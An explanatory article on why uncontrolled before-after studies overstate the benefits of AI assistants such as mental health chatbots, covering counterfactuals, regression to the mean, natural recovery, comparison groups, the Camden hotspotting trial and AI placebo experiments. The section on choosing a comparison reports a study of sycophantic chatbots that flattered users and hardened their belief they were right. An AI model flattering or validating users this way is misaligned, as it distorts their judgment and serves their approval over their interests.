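# Measuring whether AI assistants benefit their users when there is no control group

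## What a before-after study of an AI assistant measures

A before-after study measures the same people once before they start using a product and once afterwards, with no comparison group. Researchers also call this design single-arm or uncontrolled pre-post. Many claims about the benefits of AI assistants, including mental health chatbots, companion apps, coding tools and tutors, are based on such studies or on users' ratings and their own estimates of what they gained. The design alone cannot show whether the assistant caused an improvement, because it provides no information about how the same people would have fared without the assistant.

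Suppose a group of people average 15 on a depression questionnaire when they start using a chatbot, and 11 six weeks later. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the 4-point drop the chatbot caused.

The questionnaire here is the PHQ-9. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) tested it on 6,000 patients in *The PHQ-9*. Its nine questions ask how often a symptom of depression has bothered the person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. A cut-off of 10 identified 88% of the patients whom an interviewer diagnosed with major depression, and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. The GAD-7 measures anxiety with seven questions and a range of 0 to 21, and 10 is also its common cut-off for moderate symptoms. It comes from *A Brief Measure for Assessing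 Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006).

The group's average PHQ-9 score fell from 15, the bottom of the "moderately severe" range, to 11, which is "moderate". *Long-Term Outcomes of a Therapist-Supported, Smartphone-Based Intervention* gives two rules for when a patient's improvement is large enough to matter clinically: a fall of at least 5 points, or a halving of the score that ends below 10. The average change meets neither rule, though some people's scores may have fallen by 10 points while others' stayed the same. Meeting either rule would not show what caused the improvement.

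### The score they would have had anyway

The standard way to pose the causal question is the potential outcomes notation, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace back to work by Jerzy Neyman in 1923. Let B be a user's score at the start. Let Y(1) be that user's score at six weeks with the chatbot, and Y(0) the same user's score at six weeks without it. Y(0) is the counterfactual. Since lower scores are better, the attributable benefit is Y(0) − Y(1), averaged over the people who used the chatbot. The study reports something else, the within-group change, which is the average of B − Y(1). A line of algebra connects them:

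B − Y(1) = [Y(0) − Y(1)] + [B − Y(0)]

The first bracket is the benefit attributable to the chatbot, and the second is the improvement that would have happened anyway. If users' scores would have fallen to 12 without the chatbot, it improved them by 1 point. If they would have fallen to 11, it made no difference, and if they would have fallen to 10, it made them 1 point worse. The before-after study measures a 4-point improvement in all three cases.

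Nobody can observe Y(0), the outcome without the chatbot, for a person who used it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and explained when a before-after comparison gets around it. One condition is temporal stability, which means that the outcome would have stayed the same without the treatment. Holland's example is a light that comes on when somebody flicks a switch. No control is needed, because lights do not normally come on by themselves. If the light had been going on and off all evening for no apparent reason, one flick would prove little. Depression scores, loneliness and a student's grasp of algebra in the middle of term are much more like this second light, because they can change without the chatbot.

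The notation also assumes that "using the chatbot" means one thing. Wang and colleagues stress that Y(1) is well defined only if the treatment has a single version. A deployed assistant may not meet this condition, because one user may have two conversations and another sixty, and the developer may replace the underlying model in week three.

### What goes into the 4 points

Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, introduced the before-after study as a "bad example", useful for showing how many rival explanations a single group leaves open. Adapted to an AI assistant, their list gives a rough decomposition:

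observed change ≈ the assistant's effect + regression to the mean + natural recovery and outside events + expectancy + selection through dropout

Regression to the mean is the tendency of people selected for an extreme score to score closer to average the next time. Natural recovery is real improvement that happens without the intervention. Outside events range from the end of exams to a new prescription. Campbell and Stanley describe a classroom study in which students were reading Nazi propaganda in 1940 when France fell, and the news seemed more likely than the reading to have changed their attitudes. An expectancy effect is a change in how people feel, or in how they answer, because they believe the product helps. Dropout matters because the follow-up average covers only completers, the participants who supply the second measurement, and they may be the ones who were doing well.

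*Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 trials that had each split patients between no treatment, a placebo and an active treatment. According to *Not just spontaneous remission*, a 2026 paper on patients who improve before treatment begins, the 2009 paper attributed 35% of the improvement in depression to spontaneous recovery and 24% to placebo effects. By those shares, 1.4 of the 4 points would come from spontaneous recovery, about 1 from placebo and about 1.6 from the treatment. These results don't carry over directly to a chatbot, whose own effect could be larger or smaller than that of the treatments in those trials, but they make an even split between the product and everything else look quite possible.

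Whether expectancy counts as part of the product's effect depends on the alternative. If the alternative is no help at all, users' faith in the product is something the product brought about, so its effect is included in Y(0) − Y(1). That effect cancels out if the alternative is a different product that people believe in just as much.

The parts can also interact, so adding them up gives only an approximate total. A person who was going to recover anyway has fewer symptoms left for a chatbot to relieve, and a person with high hopes may use it more. Drug research has the same difficulty. In *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) questioned the usual assumption that a drug's effect is what remains after subtracting the placebo response. They gave 48 healthy volunteers painful injections in the jaw muscle, with a local anaesthetic or a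 placebo, and varied what they said about the contents. They hypothesised that the total effect would be smaller than the sum of the drug and placebo effects.

### Randomised trials and effect sizes

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the assistant and who gets the comparison condition. No one person supplies both Y(1) and Y(0), but one group supplies an average of the first and the other group an average of the second. As Holland explains, random assignment makes the groups comparable because it is unrelated to how anyone would have responded. Regression to the mean, recovery and the end of exams then affect both groups about equally, and subtraction removes them. Suppose the comparison group in the invented case goes from 15 to 12.5. The within-group changes are 4 and 2.5 points, and the between-group difference of 1.5 is the estimate of attributable benefit. (Dropout can still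 spoil it, if different sorts of people leave the two groups.)

Studies often report such results as Cohen's d, which is a change or a difference in means divided by a standard deviation, or as Hedges g, which adds a correction for small samples. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The result depends on which standard deviation researchers divide by. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 both before and after, a 4-point fall gives d = 0.8. Many researchers divide instead by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which depends on how strongly people's first and second scores correlate. The same fall then gives d = 1.26 if the correlation is 0.8 and 0.63 if it is 0.2. In *Standardized effect sizes are far from “Standardized”*, Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025) applied different formulas to the same depression trials and got a pooled benefit of psychotherapy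 over control conditions that ranged from 0.65 to 1.24.

It is a worse mistake to treat a within-group d and a between-group d as the same measure. The meta-analysis *Revisiting the debriefing debate* examined psychological debriefing, a talking session for people who have been through a traumatic event at work. Before-after studies gave an average effect of −1.78 on symptoms of post-traumatic stress, which would be a very large reduction. Randomised trials gave −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.10. The two sets of studies differed in more than design, and the before-after figure is very imprecise, but the reviewers thought it inflated enough to drop every uncontrolled study from the rest of their analysis.

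### The choice of comparison

A control group shows what happens under one alternative, which researchers have to choose. Ben Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that this choice can determine whether a chatbot's effect is positive or negative, as well as how large it is.

Tappin's main example is a study in *Science* on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with, flatter or validate their users. Participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one ended up more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise than those who got the other. If these changes are harms, this is good evidence of harm relative to the other chatbot. In one of the experiments, however, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's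 behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few people have a confidant who would do that, and many would otherwise have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might well take their side more readily than the sycophantic chatbot did. Compared with those conversations, the sycophantic chatbot could look harmless or even useful.

Tappin cites no experiment that compares sycophantic chatbots with friends, so a difference between them is only a possibility. Studies of other outcomes show more clearly that the choice of comparison changes the size of a chatbot's estimated effect than that it reverses the direction. In one loneliness experiment that Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking to the stranger, while the other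 two activities did not reduce it, so the chatbot's estimated benefit depended on the comparison. The closest result to a reversal is for factual knowledge. People who explored a topic with ChatGPT ended up better informed than people who looked at nothing and about as well informed as people who searched the web, but in some other studies they did worse than people who read material by experts. Most of this work used models that are now well out of date.

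For an AI assistant, three comparisons come up again and again, and they answer different questions. The first is no help. Trials often approximate it with a waitlist control, a group whose members expect to get the product later, as in the trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot. Waiting is not a neutral condition, though. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* reports that control groups on a waitlist improved by g = 0.37 and control groups in usual care by 0.64, so a therapy has less to beat in a waitlist trial. (The gap was no longer significant after a correction for publication bias.)

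A study has an active control when it compares the assistant with another tool, such as a journaling exercise or a simpler chatbot. A clinic or school needs this comparison when deciding what to buy.

The last comparison is with whatever people would otherwise have done. For a large population, that is a mixture of friends, television, web searches, brooding and other chatbots. Tappin considers this the correct comparison for anyone who wants to know what chatbots do to individuals and society, and that seems right. It is also the hardest to specify, because there is little good data on what chatbot use replaces, and the mixture changes as more people use chatbots. For example, a friend someone would have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot.

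The comparison implicit in a before-after study is odd because it assumes that, without the assistant, the user would have stayed the same for the six weeks after signing up.

### What the design is good for

Before-after studies are still useful. Campbell and Stanley thought them worth doing when nothing better is possible, and acceptable in much of physical science, where an experimenter can shut out other influences. For an AI assistant, they are a sensible way to find out whether people will use it, how often they return and where it goes wrong. If several users' scores get sharply worse, that is reason enough to read their conversations, even without a control group.

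Developers also have practical reasons to run before-after studies. One group is cheaper and quicker to recruit than two, and developers do not have to withhold the product from anyone. Once an assistant is widely available, it is hard to find a comparison group that will avoid both it and its competitors.

*Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness* (Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues, 2025) reports a representative before-after study, an open trial of Wayhaven, a generative AI chatbot that coaches college students. The team recruited for five days through an email newsletter at a public university in New Jersey and admitted students who screened high for depression or anxiety. Of 113 eligible students, 50 had at least one conversation and completed the surveys before and after it, and 41 answered again at one week. The team closed recruitment once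 40 had finished, so the drop from 113 may not be due entirely to refusals. At $20 a survey, the gift cards for these students cost about $2,800.

The team learned a good deal about the product. Students averaged two sessions of about 15 minutes each during the week, and nine in ten found the chatbot easy to use. After the first session, 72% said they would use it again. A week later, 59% of those still responding said so. A developer can act on figures like these without knowing how the students would have fared had they not used the chatbot.

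Average anxiety on the GAD-7 went from 14.00 before the first session to 11.14 straight after it and 9.76 a week later. Depression, on a version of the PHQ-9 that leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts, went from 13.50 to 13.46 to 10.17. Two thirds of the fall in anxiety had appeared by the end of one short conversation, although the questionnaire is designed to cover two weeks (the researchers say they adjusted the time periods so that they would not overlap). The conversation may have calmed people down, but people also tend to look better adjusted the second time they take a personality test, as Campbell and Stanley pointed out, and that could produce some of the same drop. Most of the fall in depression came over the following week, in students whom the team had picked for high scores and more than a third of whom were already in some form of mental health treatment.

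Reyes-Portillo and colleagues write that they cannot attribute the improvement to Wayhaven without a control group. They describe the open trial as a first step and call for a larger randomised trial with an active control. Yet in the same paper they conclude that Wayhaven "led to an improvement" in students' well-being.

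## Regression to the mean and recovery without help

Students qualified for the Wayhaven trial by scoring high on a questionnaire about depression or anxiety. Regression to the mean alone would tend to lower their scores at the next survey, and the drop can be large enough to make a useless product look moderately effective.

Francis Galton described regression to the mean in 1886, using the heights of parents and their children. Tall parents had children who were shorter than them on average, and short parents had children who were taller. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, a 2026 commentary, gives a numerical example in which parents and children both average 68.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children, and their heights correlate at 0.5. A parent of 70.2 inches is one standard deviation above average, but the best prediction for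 the child is 69.6 inches, only half a standard deviation above average.

The same arithmetic also predicts parents' heights from their children's. A child of 71 inches is one standard deviation above average, and the best prediction for the parent is 69.2 inches, half a standard deviation above. Regression appears whenever two measurements correlate imperfectly and somebody selects the extreme cases on one of them. It is not a force that pulls people toward the average, since children's heights cannot influence their parents' heights.

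Healy and Goldstein (1978), in *Regression to the mean*, described the idea as one of the oldest in modern statistics and still widely misunderstood. Kelly and Price (2005) recount that in 1933 the economist Horace Secrist published *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, which argued that companies were converging on mediocrity. Harold Hotelling pointed out the same year that the apparent convergence was a regression effect. Prominent economists were still making the same error in 2000.

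### Measurement error and real fluctuation

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, illustrates regression to the mean with a midterm test and a final exam. Students with extremely high midterm marks will on average have less extreme marks in the final, because part of each mark comes from temporary factors. The same is true of students with extremely low marks. A school that gives an AI tutor to the students with the worst midterm marks can therefore expect them to move up relative to the others, whether or not the tutor teaches them anything.

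A reply to that essay, *Scientific Misunderstanding*, objects that regression is a pattern and doesn't explain anything by itself. On this view, saying that scores changed "because of regression" amounts to saying that they changed because they changed. The objection seems fair, and it raises the question of what the transitory part consists of.

Regression to the mean on a depression questionnaire has two main causes. One is measurement error, meaning anything that leads a person in the same state to answer differently on different days, such as rushing or misremembering the past fortnight. The other is real fluctuation, since people have bad weeks, for example after an argument or a run of poor sleep, and then feel better.

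Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018), a post on a researchers' blog, calls regression a statistical phenomenon and not a real one. This is right when regression comes from measurement error, but misleading when it comes from fluctuation in how the user feels. A user whose bad fortnight has ended does feel better, even though the product didn't cause the improvement.

Fluctuation also explains why regression occurs in studies that have no entry score. A person who downloads a chatbot late at night has not filled in a questionnaire, so measurement error did not affect the decision, but how the person felt that night probably did. If people tend to sign up at a low point, their first scores will be worse than usual, and the average will improve as they return to normal. Similarly, a manager may buy a coding assistant after a terrible quarter, and parents may pay for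 a tutor after a failed test.

### How large the fall is

When a study does have a cut-off, a standard formula gives the fall to expect from regression alone:

expected fall = σ(1 − r) · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (c − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of scores in the whole population the users come from, and c is the cut-off, which lies z standard deviations above the mean. The correlation between the same people's first and second scores, when nothing intervenes, is r. The height of the standard normal curve at z is φ(z), and the area under it to the left of z is Φ(z), so 1 − Φ(z) is the proportion of people who score above the cut-off.

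People above the cut-off start, on average, σφ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) above the population mean μ. At the second measurement they keep, on average, a fraction r of that excess, so the expected fall is (1 − r)σφ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)).

This assumes that the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each set of scores is bell-shaped and the relationship between them is linear. It also assumes that the population's mean and standard deviation stay the same between the two measurements, and that nobody drops out. Real questionnaire scores fit these assumptions only roughly. For instance, PHQ-9 totals cannot go below 0, but about 5% of the normal curve in the example below is below 0.

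Suppose a developer tests an app that does nothing. It recruits from people looking for help, whose PHQ-9 scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6, and admits those who score 10 or more. Scores six weeks apart correlate at 0.55. The cut-off equals the mean, so z is 0, φ(0) is 0.399 and 1 − Φ(0) is 0.5. The users therefore start 6 × 0.399/0.5 = 4.8 points above the population mean, at 14.8. Six weeks later they average 10 + 0.55 × 4.8 = 12.6, a fall of 2.2 points.

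Cohen's d makes this change look bigger because cutting off the lower half of the population also shrinks the standard deviation of first scores, from 6 to about 3.6. Dividing the 2.2-point change by 3.6 gives d = 0.6, conventionally a medium effect, even though the app does nothing. With the original standard deviation of 6, d would be 0.36.

The result depends heavily on r and on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | r | Average at start | Average at follow-up | Fall | Baseline SD | d |
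|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 14.8 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 14.8 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 18.4 | 14.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.34 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 18.4 | 16.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 0.60 |

The developer could also report how many users no longer had moderate symptoms. With a cut-off of 10, about 31% of those admitted would score below 10 at follow-up if the correlation were 0.55, and about 20% if it were 0.8.

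Dividing the 2.2 points between error and fluctuation requires one more assumption. If 15% of the variance in scores is measurement error, 30% is fluctuation that passes within six weeks, and 55% reflects people's usual levels, then about 0.7 of the 2.2 points comes from error and would disappear if users filled in the questionnaire again the next day. The rest comes from bad spells ending, which takes longer.

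Even without a sharp cut-off, as long as admission depends only on the first score, the expected fall is (1 − r) times the gap between the group's starting average and the population mean. Choosing the right population is difficult. *Scientific Misunderstanding* points out that even the direction in which a person is expected to move can depend on the reference group. In the example, users who start at 14.8 should fall by 2.2 points if they come from a population with a mean of 10. If they come from the general public, with a mean of perhaps 4 and the same r of 0.55, they should fall by 4.9. A developer usually knows neither the population mean nor r for the people who sign up.

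### Why the most severe users improve most

Evaluations of mental health products often report that the people with the worst symptoms improved most. The inert app would produce the same finding, so the finding doesn't show that a product helped the people who needed it most. With the inert app, the score of a user who starts at x is expected to fall by (1 − r)(x − μ), which is 0 points for a user who starts at 10, 2.25 for one who starts at 15 and 4.5 for one who starts at 20.

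*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a before-after study with this pattern. The researchers tested an early prototype made by their employer, Spring Health, on 125 adults with at least mild depression or anxiety, whom they paid to use it for about an hour a week for two weeks. Retention was 95%, so dropout is a minor concern. They measured depression with the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts. Among the 96 people who scored 5 or more at baseline, depression fell by 1.3 points, or g = −0.32 (the minus sign means fewer symptoms).

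The team then estimated how the change varied with the starting score. The predicted effect was −0.29 for people who started at 10, −0.57 at 12.5, −0.84 at 15 and −1.12 at 17.5. The team takes this as a sign that the prototype could produce clinically meaningful effects in people with more severe symptoms, and thinks it partly explains why trials of two more mature chatbots, Therabot and Ash, reported larger effects.

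Multiplying these figures by the baseline standard deviation of 4.10 turns them back into points. The predicted fall is about 1.2 points for someone who starts at 10 and 3.4 for someone who starts at 15, so each extra point at baseline goes with an extra fall of about 0.45. An inert product would give the same slope if scores two weeks apart correlated at 0.55. (The paper's table of coefficients puts the slope for depression at 0.64, which does not match its predictions. For anxiety the two agree, at 0.27.)

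Extended to lower starting scores, the line crosses zero change at about 7.4 and implies that people who started at 5 got about a point worse. Regression toward an average of about 7.4 would produce both the improvement at high scores and the worsening at low ones. That is a more plausible explanation than the chatbot relieving severe depression and aggravating mild depression.

People who never received a new treatment also improve more when their symptoms are worse at the start. Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, pooled the control groups of 107 randomised trials of digital treatments for depression, with 11,803 participants. Within eight weeks, control groups with mild symptoms at baseline had improved by g = 0.12, those with moderate symptoms by 0.32 and those with severe symptoms by 0.57. The mild groups may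 also have had less room to improve.

Graupensperger and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could have contributed to the improvement and that they can't definitively attribute it to the chatbot. But they add that it appears larger than the short-term changes usually seen on waitlists, especially at higher severity, and cite the meta-analysis by Tong and colleagues. The pilot's average improvement of 0.32 (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.52) doesn't fit this claim well, because it lies between the improvements in that meta-analysis for waitlist groups (0.23) and for control groups of all kinds (0.36). The comparison at higher severity sets a prediction for individuals who start at 15 beside the averages of whole trials, which are different quantities. The pilot's length does favour their claim, because two weeks left less time for natural recovery than an eight-week trial does.

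The chatbot may still have had an effect. If it had lowered everybody's score by one point, the slope would be the same and the whole line would sit one point lower, which is hard to detect without knowing the population mean. It may also have helped severely depressed people more. If untreated scores correlated at 0.7 over two weeks, for example, regression would account for a slope of 0.30, and the remaining 0.15 would need another explanation. Tong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.59 for their control groups, the median in an earlier review of 123 studies. But most of their follow-ups were longer than two weeks, and correlations usually weaken with time, so 0.59 may be too low for a two-week study.

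The pilot's other outcomes are slightly more informative, because the team did not choose people directly for extreme scores on them. Psychological distress fell by 0.21, well-being rose by 0.19 and loneliness fell by a non-significant 0.11. Regression should be weaker on these measures because they correlate only partly with the ones used for selection, and the changes were smaller. But a chatbot designed to relieve depression and anxiety could also produce smaller changes on other measures.

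A randomised trial would answer this question. Regression to the mean would produce a slope in both groups, so only a difference between the slopes would suggest that severely depressed people benefit more.

### Recovery, other treatment and the calendar

Many people with depression get better without treatment. *Estimating remission from untreated major depression* (Whiteford, Harris and colleagues, 2012) combined 19 studies and estimated that, among adults in primary care, 23% of untreated cases remit within three months, 32% within six months and 53% within a year. *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety* (Roach, Stanislaus Sureshkumar and colleagues, 2023) found that 54% of young people with untreated depression or anxiety recovered within a year.

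Most chatbot studies last a few weeks, and remission rates without treatment are much lower over such short periods. Mekonen, Ford and colleagues (2022), in *What is the short-term remission rate for people with untreated depression?*, pooled 16 waitlist trials with a median follow-up of eight weeks. Only 12.5% of people remitted (confidence interval 7.8% to 18%), and the reviewers call short-term remission without treatment uncommon. The shorter follow-up would explain much of the difference from the older estimate, since if 23% of people remit at a steady rate over three months, about 15% will have done so by eight weeks. Whiteford and colleagues also found lower remission in waitlist samples than in primary care.

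A trial in family practices found a far higher rate of recovery. *Depression Outcomes in Adults Attending Family Practice Were Not Improved by Screening* reports that the vast majority of cases of depression resolved within 12 weeks, even when neither the patient nor the doctor received the screening result. Screening, stepped care and online therapy did no better than the control condition. But the doctors may already have recognised the depression and been treating it, which the researchers could not check without access to clinical charts.

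Even the low estimate is enough to change an average score. If one user in eight recovers over eight weeks, going from 15 to 4 on the PHQ-9, and everyone else stays the same, the group's average falls by 1.4 points.

Adding those 1.4 points to the 2.2 from the inert app would count some of the improvement twice, because natural recovery and regression overlap. In a population with a stable mean, some people are recovering at any time while others are falling ill. A study that admits only people who are ill will record the recoveries but miss most of the new cases. The correlation r already reflects these recoveries, because people who recover between two measurements lower it. Remission rates also include some regression, because many studies count anyone who drops below a threshold as remitted, including people who were only just above it.

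Users may also be getting other help. Among the control participants studied by Tong and colleagues, an average of 45% were taking antidepressants, in the half of the trials that reported it. Groups that could continue their usual care improved by 0.39 within eight weeks, 0.65 by about six months and 0.95 by about a year. Waitlist groups improved by 0.23 within eight weeks and 0.29 by about six months. Some of the later figures are probably too high because of publication bias. Correcting for it cut the average for all control groups between 25 and 48 weeks from 0.81 to 0.57. Still, researchers can expect a larger improvement in a six-month before-after study than in a six-week one, even if the product doesn't help. If some users sign up for a chatbot the same week they see a doctor about medication, the measured improvement will include the medication's effect as well as any effect of the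 chatbot.

The time of year can shift the whole population's mean, which the formula assumes is stable. If a university launches a chatbot in the last weeks of term and surveys students again in the holidays, its results will also include the effect of exams ending. A study that starts in the holidays and ends in exam season could make a helpful chatbot look harmful. Season may also affect adults, and not always in the product's favor. The Spring Health pilot ran from September to November, when the days were getting shorter across the United States.

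### The Camden trial

The clearest example of how far a before-after comparison can mislead is a programme run by the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers in New Jersey. The coalition sought out "superutilizers", patients with complex problems who were repeatedly admitted to hospital. After each patient left hospital, nurses, social workers and health workers visited them at home, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. A 2011 *New Yorker* article made the approach, known as hotspotting, famous, and federal money helped spread it to other cities. At the time, the evidence for it consisted of a before-after analysis of 36 patients' spending and a non-randomised comparison at four of the newer sites.

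*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care. In the programme group, the share of patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. But 62.3% of that group were readmitted within 180 days, compared with 61.7% of the control group. After adjustment, the programme group's readmission rate was 0.8 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 6.0 points lower to 7.6 points higher.

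The entry rule explains the size of the apparent improvement. Patients enrolled during a hospital stay and qualified only if they had at least one other admission in the previous six months. The "before" figure was therefore always going to be 100%, and the "after" figure could only match it or look better.

The average number of admissions fell less sharply, from 1.72 in the six months before enrolment to 1.52 in the six months after in the programme group, and from 1.78 to 1.54 in the control group. In both groups, admissions climbed steeply in the six months before enrolment, peaked, and then fell quickly. With an earlier baseline, the same before-after method could have made the programme appear to increase admissions, because the probability of an admission was 29 percentage points higher after enrolment than in the period from 12 to 18 months before it.

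These figures come from hospital records, so patients' memories and hopes did not affect the counts of admissions, and measurement error was presumably small. The fall in admissions after enrollment was almost entirely real fluctuation. People enrolled at an unusually bad time, and that time passed. Someone who turns to a chatbot in a crisis is in much the same position.

The programme may still have helped patients. The trial was too small to rule out a reduction of a few percentage points, and it did not measure less tangible benefits such as better relationships with doctors. Patients in the programme were also more likely to receive food assistance, by 4.6 percentage points after adjustment.

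### Partial remedies

A developer who can't run a randomised trial can still reduce regression to the mean, for example by using separate measurements for admission and for the baseline. Scientifically Sound recommends taking them on different occasions. In the example of the inert app, a second questionnaire the next day would remove the 0.7 points due to measurement error, because new errors would replace the ones that helped people qualify. The remaining 1.4 points would stay, because people would still be in their bad spells. Giving the second questionnaire several weeks later would remove most of those points as well.

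The benefit is easy to lose in the analysis. Graupensperger and colleagues screened people with short two-question versions of the questionnaires, then gave them the full ones in a separate baseline survey. But they restricted the depression results to people who scored 5 or more in that baseline survey, so they were again selecting on the baseline. Scores that spread out afterwards are a sign of this kind of selection. The standard deviation rose from 4.10 to 4.39 for depression and from 4.10 to 4.73 for anxiety. In the inert example, where the cut-off excludes far more people, it rises from 3.6 to 5.4.

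Averaging several baseline measurements also helps. If the inert app admitted people on the average of two scores taken some weeks apart, and any two scores correlated at 0.55, the expected fall would shrink from 2.2 points to 1.2. Repeated baselines can also show a trend, as in Camden, where three years of quarterly admissions made the peak obvious. Many developers of coding tools and tutors could use repeated baselines with little effort, because version control systems and school records often go back well before the product arrived.

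In a run-in period, researchers measure people for some time before giving them the product. The *Hotspotters Project*, a Dutch study of integrated care for people with problems in several areas of life, has planned a control period of two to eight months before the intervention starts. Its designers expect care use to regress toward the mean during that time, and expect to be able to observe it. With a mental health app, a run-in means that people who want help now have to wait for it. Some will leave, and those who recover while waiting may no longer want the product, so the people who remain may be more persistently unwell than the usual users. Even with a run-in, natural recovery can continue after people get the product.

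A longer follow-up does not rule out regression to the mean. *Treating Depression in Adolescents and Young Adults Using Remote Intensive Outpatient Programs* followed 129 clients of a remote treatment programme without a control group. Depression scores fell from 14.7 at intake to 10.1 at discharge and were still 10.0 three months later. The paper argues that spontaneous remission was not the only factor, because scores stopped falling when treatment stopped. This is some evidence against steady natural recovery. But regression to the mean predicts the same pattern, because scores would fall as people's bad spells ended and then stay at their usual level.

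Statistical adjustment can't do much with a single group. Scientifically Sound suggests analysis of covariance, which adjusts for people's baseline scores, but using it to evaluate an intervention requires a comparison group. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends looking at periods with no intervention, or at control groups from other research, to see how much change to expect. The 2008 paper *Regression toward the mean* offers a method for uncontrolled studies in which the population mean is unknown.

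A simple version of the same idea is to calculate the population mean at which regression would explain the whole result. For depression in the Spring Health pilot, with a correlation of 0.55, that mean is about 7.4. If the true mean were 9, regression would account for only about 0.5 of the 1.3 points, leaving 0.8 for the chatbot, natural recovery and everything else.

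## Expectations and self-reported improvement

The Camden trial used hospital records, but most studies of AI assistants rely on users' own reports, collected through a symptom questionnaire or a direct question such as how much time the tool saved. Believing in a product can affect these reports in several ways.

Someone who expects a chatbot to relieve anxiety may worry less because of that expectation, in which case a lower GAD-7 score reflects a real improvement. Scores can also fall because of a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, although they feel no different.

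People may also start to use the scale differently, which psychologists call response shift. After six weeks of discussing panic attacks with a chatbot, a user might answer "several days" for a two-week period that they would once have rated "more than half the days". Their score would fall even though their anxiety had not changed. The score could also rise if the user had learned to notice symptoms.

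Finally, users can be wrong about what would have happened without the assistant. To answer "How much did this help you?", they have to compare their life with the assistant to a life without it, which neither they nor the researcher has observed.

A control group deals with some of these problems better than others:

| | What changes | With a waitlist control | With an equally believable control product |
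|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement through expectation | How the user feels | Counts as part of the benefit | Cancels out |
| Demand effect | What the user reports | Remains | Mostly cancels out |
| Response shift | What a given score means | Remains, unless waiting changes people's standards too | Cancels out if both products change standards equally |
| Wrong counterfactual | The user's estimate of the gain | Researchers can measure the gain instead | Researchers can measure the gain instead |

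### Experiments with AI that isn't there

Researchers can study the effect of expectations on their own by telling people that an AI is helping them when it isn't. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) did this with word puzzles in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. In their first online experiment, they told a third of the 369 participants that an AI was watching them through the webcam and adjusting the difficulty, another third that it was responding to their errors, and the rest that they would get no help. Nobody got any help, but both descriptions of the AI raised people's expectations, and neither significantly changed their error rates. In the second experiment, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed webcam AI. They rated their own performance higher with it, even after they had finished, but their error rates again did not differ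 significantly.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to create low expectations as well as high ones. Their 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, once with a fake AI "active" and once with it "inactive". The researchers told about half of them that the AI was unreliable and had worsened earlier users' performance. The warning made little difference, and people still tended to expect better results with the AI on.

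Participants estimated their scores both before and after the task. On average, they estimated 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. Their measured accuracy was 90.1% with it and 89.4% without, a difference of about 1.4 answers in 200, so the estimated gain of 12 answers was about nine times the measured one. Their reactions were also slightly faster with the AI on, at 604 milliseconds against 611, but they sped up more with practice, from 619 milliseconds in the first half of the session to 596 in the second. The difference in speed between having the AI on and off was no larger among people who said afterwards that they had believed in the AI, which weakens the case that belief caused it.

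Newer experiments give a more mixed picture. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an office mouse. They falsely told the students in one condition that predictive AI was smoothing the cursor's path, and in another that a sensor was feeding their heart rate and other signals to a model. They staged a setup error to make the story convincing. On a scale from 1 to 7, expected performance rose from 3.6 with the plain mouse to about 5.6 with either fake AI. After the students used the mouse, however, their ratings of its usability and of their workload did not differ significantly between conditions, and a combined measure of speed and accuracy was almost identical in all three. With 28 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

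In interviews, many of the same students described the "predictive" mouse as smoother or faster, and one liked not having to make such large hand movements. Some of this may be a demand effect, because a supervisor had read them a technical description of the AI's benefits. The same may be true of their expectation ratings, which they gave just after hearing that description. Von Felten and colleagues used the interviews to check for demand effects and found that nobody suspected the deception. But students who believed in the AI could still have given the answer they thought was wanted.

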